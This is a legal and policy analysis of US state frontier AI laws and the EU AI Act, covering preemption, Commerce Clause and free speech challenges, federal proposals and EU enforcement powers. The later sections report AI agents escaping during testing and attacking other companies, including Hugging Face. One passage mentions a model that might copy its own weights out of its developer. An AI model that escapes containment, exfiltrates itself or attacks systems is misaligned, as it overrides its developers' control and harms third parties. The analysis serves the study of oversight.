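A developer could escape any of these state duties by persuading a court that the state had no power to impose it. States may normally pass laws to protect their residents' health and safety, so the developer would have to explain why this law is different. It could argue that federal law overrides the state law (preemption), that the state law burdens trade between states too heavily, or that it forces the company to speak in violation of the First Amendment.

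No court seems to have ruled on a frontier AI law yet, and there is no public sign of a lawsuit against the laws in California, New York or Illinois. Rulings on other state laws suggest that courts are fairly likely to uphold a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours, and less likely to uphold a requirement to publish risk assessments.

### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt, or override, state law by expressly saying so in a statute. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of airline deregulation, when Congress also barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. Courts also find state law preempted when a company can't obey both state and federal law, when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states.

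No federal statute preempts state AI regulation (Estrada 2025), so a state's framework, audit, reporting and shutdown rules would probably all survive a preemption challenge today. Congress clearly has the power to change that, according to Farlow's *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on most state AI laws from a budget bill.

### The December 2025 executive order

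President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, after Congress declined to block them. The order can't override a state law by itself, because the Constitution gives supremacy to federal statutes and treaties, not to a president's policy. A president can tell federal officials to sue a state, but the state law stays in force unless a court blocks it. A federal agency's rule can override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to write that rule.

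The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and encouraged agencies to consider withholding federal money from states whose laws were "onerous" (*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, Harvard Law Review, 2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW that the president had "no free-standing authority" to do either without Congress (*Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*). Weiser is right that the president can't punish states at will, but the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law that violates the Constitution.

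On January 9, 2026, the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Commerce Department refers laws to the task force. The founding memo lists interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations among the possible grounds for a suit, CBS News reported in *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

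The department's best-known cases since then have concerned other kinds of AI law:

- In April 2026, xAI sued to block a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The department joined the suit two weeks later and argued that the law itself required discrimination by race and sex, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July, as Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), so the case is unlikely to settle much.
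- In August, the department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

Neither case is much of a model for challenging a frontier law. The department's argument in Colorado depended on how the law treated race and sex, which the frontier laws don't mention. A second Justice Department task force, announced in November, instead coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

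The department may also have trouble using the interstate commerce argument. Private companies regularly sue on this ground, but *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a series on the Yale law journal blog Notice & Comment, questions whether the department can. Even if it can't, the states may not be protected for long, since a developer could sue in its own name.

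### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. Courts have inferred from this a rule, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even when Congress has not acted. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, explains the rule.

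A state law that favors local businesses over out-of-state ones is almost always invalid. The frontier AI laws don't do this, since they apply to developers wherever they are headquartered, and much of the burden of California's law falls on Californian companies.

A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike must pass a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which Notice & Comment calls the Supreme Court's major test for such laws. The law fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its fruit in the state, mainly so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The grower would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant to comply, and the Court rejected the order.

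*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. This division is reasonable, but the Supreme Court doesn't require it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all the farms affected were in other states. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which criticizes state laws of this kind, acknowledges that the Court has become reluctant to weigh their local benefits against harm in other states.

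R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* replies that AI is much more closely tied to interstate commerce than pork is. This argument has some merit, because a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest in Ohio, but a developer can't cheaply train one frontier model for Illinois and another for Ohio. The difference would matter for a state rule about how to train a model. It matters much less for the present laws, because a company can publish a framework, hire an auditor and file an incident report without changing its model. These duties also cost very little compared with a large developer's revenue.

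A shutdown order is harder to defend because it could affect customers in every state. If California cut off only Californian users, the order would resemble the pork law. An order stopping the model everywhere would require a court to weigh the disruption against the danger, and good evidence of an imminent catastrophe could justify a very large burden. California would have the weakest case if it tried to stop a company with no Californian business from training a model in Texas. *Ross* didn't overrule older decisions that bar states from directly controlling transactions entirely outside their borders. In 2025 a federal appeals court relied on that principle to block a Minnesota law on drug prices.

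### The First Amendment limit on forced disclosure

A law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech. Courts judge such laws by one of three tests, which Sokhansanj and Arnold explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026):

1. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say, the state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. Few laws pass.
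2. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and not go further than necessary.
3. Under the most lenient test, the state may require purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

The outcome often depends on which test the court chooses. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, used strict scrutiny to block two California disclosure laws. One required social media companies to report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested, however, that a law could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. The other law required online services to assess their products' risks to children. Companies would have given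 those assessments to the state in confidence, so confidentiality may not be enough to protect SB 53's summaries of in-house risk.

#### The climate disclosure ruling

The best guide to how the Ninth Circuit might treat a frontier AI law is its November 9, 2026 decision on California's climate disclosure laws. The court allowed the state to require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but found that the state probably could not require reports on how climate change might affect their finances, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). Emissions figures describe what a company has done, while the risk reports require predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. The judges were divided, and the losing side can ask for a rehearing or Supreme Court review,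 according to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026).

If courts apply the same distinction to AI, an incident report resembles an emissions figure, since it mostly states what happened and when. The framework requirement also has a good chance of being upheld, because a framework describes the company's own practices and the law doesn't prescribe what the company must believe about AI. SB 53 lets companies write their own standards, which critics object to, and this makes the law easier to defend as a disclosure rule.

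The requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments is more likely to be struck down, because these summaries look more like the climate risk reports. California could reply that preventing mass deaths is a much stronger interest than informing investors, and that it asks companies only to summarize assessments they make by their own methods. A court might accept this, but under strict scrutiny it would also ask whether the state could achieve its aim while restricting speech less. The court in the climate case suggested regulating emissions directly, and the equivalent for AI would be a binding safety standard. California's November plan might therefore be easier to defend on free speech grounds than the milder disclosure law it would build on.

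An audit duty mainly regulates conduct, because the company has to hire an auditor and open its records. The duty to publish the auditor's findings does compel speech, but a finding that a company skipped a promised test is a fact about its own operations. A shutdown order doesn't compel speech, though a developer could still argue that a model's answers are protected speech, as xAI did in Colorado (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). That argument would be weak against an order to stop a model from hacking hospitals, and stronger if officials seemed to object to the model's opinions.

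#### The training data case

xAI is also challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, declined to block the law. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. But he also found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). xAI also complained that the law was too vague, and Bernal found that claim unlikely to succeed because the law lists what a summary must cover. SB 53 has similar lists.

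xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit judges who heard the case on November 18 seemed skeptical of its arguments, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by November 28, as Popular AI noted in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Such a ruling would bind federal trial courts in California, but not those in New York and Illinois, which are under other appeals courts. A narrow ruling for California wouldn't settle much for SB 53 either, since the list of data sources at issue in the case is much more factual than the forecasts of catastrophe SB 53 requires.

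### How state laws try to survive a challenge

As a precaution, a state can limit a law to activity with a clear link to the state. New York's law covers only models with some activity in the state. This excludes very little, because almost any public model has users there, but it could exclude a model that a company uses only in-house in California. Such a limit is less necessary for SB 53, because many of the developers it covers are headquartered in California.

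Oldham's withdrawn ballot measure had closer links to California because it tied coverage, charges and compensation to research, revenue and job losses there. A company would have had little basis to complain that California was charging it for activity in Texas. But it could have avoided the measure by moving its research to Texas. New York's test is much harder to avoid, because a company would also have to give up its New York users.

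A state can also reduce conflict with federal rules by accepting equivalent federal incident reports, as all three do. This weakens the argument that state reporting is an excessive burden and makes companies less likely to face contradictory instructions.

A severability clause, such as the one in SB 53, is meant to keep the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. California could then lose the published risk summaries but keep incident reporting and whistleblower protections. In the climate case, the trial court must now decide whether it can separate the invalid part of the emissions law from the rest. If it can't, Morrison Foerster expects California to be unable to enforce any of that law for now.

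### What the federal proposals would leave to the states

Congress could make most of these constitutional arguments unnecessary by overriding the state laws. The four current proposals differ greatly in how much they would override.

| Proposal | What states could not do | Duration | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Adopt or enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Three years | General laws, and rules on how companies offer AI and how people use it |
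| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting | No end date | General laws, and rules on AI users, the protection of minors and the state's own purchases |
| Lori Trahan's reported rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | Keep AI laws that are less strict than the federal one | Not reported | Stricter AI laws |
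| Senate draft | Not known in detail, but it would override state AI laws | Not known | Not known |

The three-year bar would probably affect the three frontier laws most, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Framework and audit duties would be hard for states to keep, since they largely concern how a company builds and tests a model. States might keep some duties to report incidents involving public models, but not duties to report incidents during training. A state could probably order a company to cut off public access to a model but not to stop training it.

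The word "new" in the FRONTIER Act could cause years of litigation. It might mean duties that a state creates after the act passes, which would not affect SB 53. Or it might mean any duty beyond the federal ones. The act would bar states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which supports the second reading. Either way, the U.S. House text would stop California from requiring developers to give licensed verifiers access to their models to check for catastrophic risks.

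The same clause covers AI models of every size. The federal official in charge could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, and states could not require catastrophic-risk reports on models below that threshold. Models like Anthropic's efficient 2026 releases could therefore fall outside both the federal and state rules.

The clause doesn't mention whistleblower protections or shutdown orders, and the bill's limits on emergency orders apply only to federal officials. California might therefore keep a shutdown power but lose the reports and audits it would use to decide when to order a shutdown. A developer would argue that a state shutdown obstructed the federal procedure, especially if the secretary of commerce had already decided not to act. In return, state attorneys general who signed up to receive the federal verifiers' reports could sue very large developers for breaking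 the federal verification rules, though a federal suit over the same violation would take priority.

Under Trahan's version, courts would have to decide what counts as less strict. A 48-hour reporting window is stricter than a 72-hour one, but it is harder to say whether an audit is less strict if it checks more documents but happens half as often. The Senate draft would override state AI laws too, according to Stan, but nobody can judge how far without a published text.

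### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. This makes a sweeping ban on state AI laws much less likely, but Democrats can't pass Trahan's version alone. They would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. The state laws will therefore probably stay in force through much of 2027 unless a court blocks them.

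More states may pass their own rules. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships. If several of those states adopt different audit or reporting rules, companies will have better evidence for their complaint about a patchwork of state laws, and they and Republicans in Congress may become more willing to accept a strict national law to get uniform rules.

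## How the European Union regulates the same developers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have to follow the European Union's AI Act even if American courts struck down every state frontier law. The *EU AI Act* (2024) applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through its AI Office.

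### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission's official text of *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold without a new law. METR notes that the AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold.

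A developer whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under SB 53 but would have the full set in Europe. The EU has no revenue test, so even a startup with almost no revenue would have the full set if it trained such a model.

Models on the market before August 2, 2025 don't have to comply until August 2, 2027, according to the European Commission.

### The four duties and the Code of Practice

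Article 55 of the Act gives developers of these models four main duties:

1. test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to find systemic risks;
2. assess and reduce those risks;
3. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

The second duty goes well beyond SB 53, which requires a developer to describe how it handles catastrophic risk and then do what it described. The EU's AI Act requires the developer to reduce the risk, so a weak plan can break the law even if the company follows it fully. But the Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

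A Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies and others. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the lighter paperwork and greater legal certainty a strong incentive to sign. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance in some other way, and can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

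The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. All of these companies must obey the Act if they offer their models in Europe, whether or not they signed.

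Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework and shares it with the AI Office. Before it puts a model on the market, it must also send the office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The company chooses its own danger thresholds, as it does under the state laws, but it must defend them to a regulator that can disagree.

The chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". The state laws don't cover harmful manipulation. Signatories must also set a security goal that includes, at a minimum, protecting their models from outside hackers who don't work for a government and from insiders. Insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights out of the company. SB 53 requires a company to describe its security but sets no minimum.

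### Outside evaluators

The Act doesn't require outside testing, as CSIS points out. The requirement comes from the Code, so Meta could argue that it is allowed to show its models are safe in another way. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters in Lisbon in November that outside testing was an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

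Signatories should have independent evaluators assess each new model, and reassess their most capable models at least every six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives two exceptions. A company can skip the assessment if it has already shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

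The first exception makes sense for small updates, but it depends on the company being right that its new model is safe, which is what an evaluator would check. The second is a practical response to the shortage of evaluators, but it could reward a company for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, unless the AI Office looks closely at what counts as a reasonable effort.

The Code provides for more access to models than any of the state laws. It recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release. They may also get a version with few safeguards and access to the model's hidden layers, which helped most in the lie detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues. However, the Code lets a company limit deep access that would endanger the model's security.

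Unlike the yearly auditor in Illinois, a European evaluator tests the model itself, so it could find that a model is dangerous even if the developer kept all its commitments. But the evaluator probably wouldn't notice if the developer ignored its framework after release, because it isn't asked to examine the company's records. In Europe, the AI Office is responsible for that. From 2028 the largest developers will face both the Illinois audit and the European evaluation, and each should catch problems the other misses.

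### What the Commission can do

The European Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, it can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code. It can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists, whose alerts can also prompt an evaluation.

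Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer promises to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the case. The White House Accord has no equivalent.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The €15 million figure could be much harsher on a small company, since a lab with €20 million in turnover could in theory have to pay three-quarters of it.

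Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documents, copyright and legal representatives, but omits the four duties in Article 55. To demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can still fine a developer for breaking Article 55, and Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission asks a developer to withdraw a model. But a developer that wanted to delay could argue about which of these powers the Commission should have used.

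Article 93 also has no emergency procedure. The Commission would have to request a withdrawal and fine the developer if it refused, whereas a shutdown order under California's November plan would take effect immediately. The Commission's process might work well for a model that is too risky to sell but poorly for one that is already attacking hospitals.

The European Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers when talks aren't sufficient.

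### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Officials said on July 31, 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their models' attacks on other companies before telling the public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers at that point, but by August 26 it had used them to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

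In October the Commission confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models. This was still only a request for information, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described it as the start of an investigation. On November 6 the Commission asked both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It received replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

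On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings or fined either company.

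Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. European law shares a weakness with the state laws, since a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. But the Commission heard about the major attacks early and can fine companies that don't answer its questions.

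### Whether the Act covers testing before release

The companies have a serious legal defense. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research before release. Read literally, these provisions mean the Act does not cover an unreleased model that escapes during a test.

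The same article does not exempt testing in "real world conditions", but the argument that the attack on Hugging Face counts as such testing is weak. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, carried out to gather data, and OpenAI never intended its models to attack Hugging Face.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) also explains that the exception for models used only inside a company doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. However, that explanation relies on the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but can't override its articles. The Commission's position would be strongest for a model already on sale in Europe when it escaped, because the exclusion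 applies only to activity before a model's release.

In October, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex (2026) that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes.

Under this position, the law would cover the reporting of an escape but might not cover the mistakes that led to it. If the law applies only once a model escapes, the Commission will find it hard to punish a developer for a badly secured test. Bloomberg's sources suggested a bolder approach, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A court may have to decide whether the Act allows that.

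The state laws are much clearer here because they cover unreleased frontier models. But their definition of an incident was too narrow to include the Hugging Face attack, while the Code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches. A law with California's coverage of unreleased models and the Code's list of incidents would have worked better in this case than either did.

### European whistleblower law

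Since August 2, 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Before then, it could protect an AI worker only if the report also concerned another subject it covered, such as data protection or product safety. Each member country applies the directive through its own national law.

The directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees in any role, former employees, job applicants, shareholders, freelancers and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. If the developer in the nerve agent example were in Paris instead of San Francisco, the directive could protect the billing engineer and the outside tester as well as the safety researcher. People can also go to the press if officials fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. If an employer takes action against whistleblowers after they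 report, it has to prove that it had another reason.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive only covers reports of breaches of the law, so it doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that is legal. This limit matters less in Europe than in California, because releasing a model with a serious unaddressed risk may breach the AI Act. To be protected, a whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true.

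The main limit on these protections is geographic. METR describes them as enforceable for employees whose contracts are governed by EU law, which excludes most of the researchers who build frontier models in San Francisco. Those researchers can still send a confidential report through the AI Office's online tool, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes as open to people working with AI providers. But if their employer fired them for reporting, they would probably have to rely on American law. Signatories of the Code have also promised not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities.

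### The European and state models compared

| | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The company, in its own framework | The Act sets general duties and the Code adds detail; the company sets risk thresholds and must justify them |
| Who checks | State officials, with limited access; in Illinois, a yearly auditor from 2028 | The AI Office, which can evaluate models; outside evaluators under the Code |
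| What the public sees | Frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions; in Illinois, a redacted audit report | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What a regulator can stop | No power to stop a model because it is dangerous | The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million; $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

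#### The case that Europe's approach is stronger

CSIS concludes that EU law covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law. EU law also comes closer to answering the main criticism of SB 53, that a company can comply by making weak promises and keeping them. European officials receive documents that California does not, can test models themselves and can impose fines large enough to matter to a rich company.

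The European rules, however, give the public less information. If the Code were the only rule, a company could withhold from the public much of the material that the Midas Project and Zhu relied on, sharing it only with the AI Office. Compared with the state laws, the European rules rely more on competent officials and less on outsiders to check companies.

#### The case that it is slower or heavier

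In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to delay the AI Act by two years. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that the companies found the rules unclear and thought the Code went beyond the law. The Commission refused, but later postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027. It kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

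Their complaint has some merit for a company like Mistral, which has far less money than OpenAI but could face similar duties. A revenue test for the most expensive requirements would help such companies, but it would also exempt any small lab that built a dangerous model. The complaint is weaker for the largest American developers, because most have signed the Code and already do much of this work, so a state could require a copy of the model report they send to the AI Office at very little extra cost.

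Slow enforcement is a more serious problem. Developers had a full year in which the Commission couldn't fine them. Formal cases may also take a long time, judging by the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, soon after that law began to apply to the largest platforms, but didn't fine the company until December 2025. A frontier model may be obsolete long before a case of that length ends.

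The AI Office is also short of staff, and it can't make much use of its powers to test models without enough people who know how to test them. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain recommending that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Trump's accusation that the EU uses its technology laws to target American companies may also make the Commission more cautious. California sued OpenAI while the Commission was still waiting for answers to its second set of questions.
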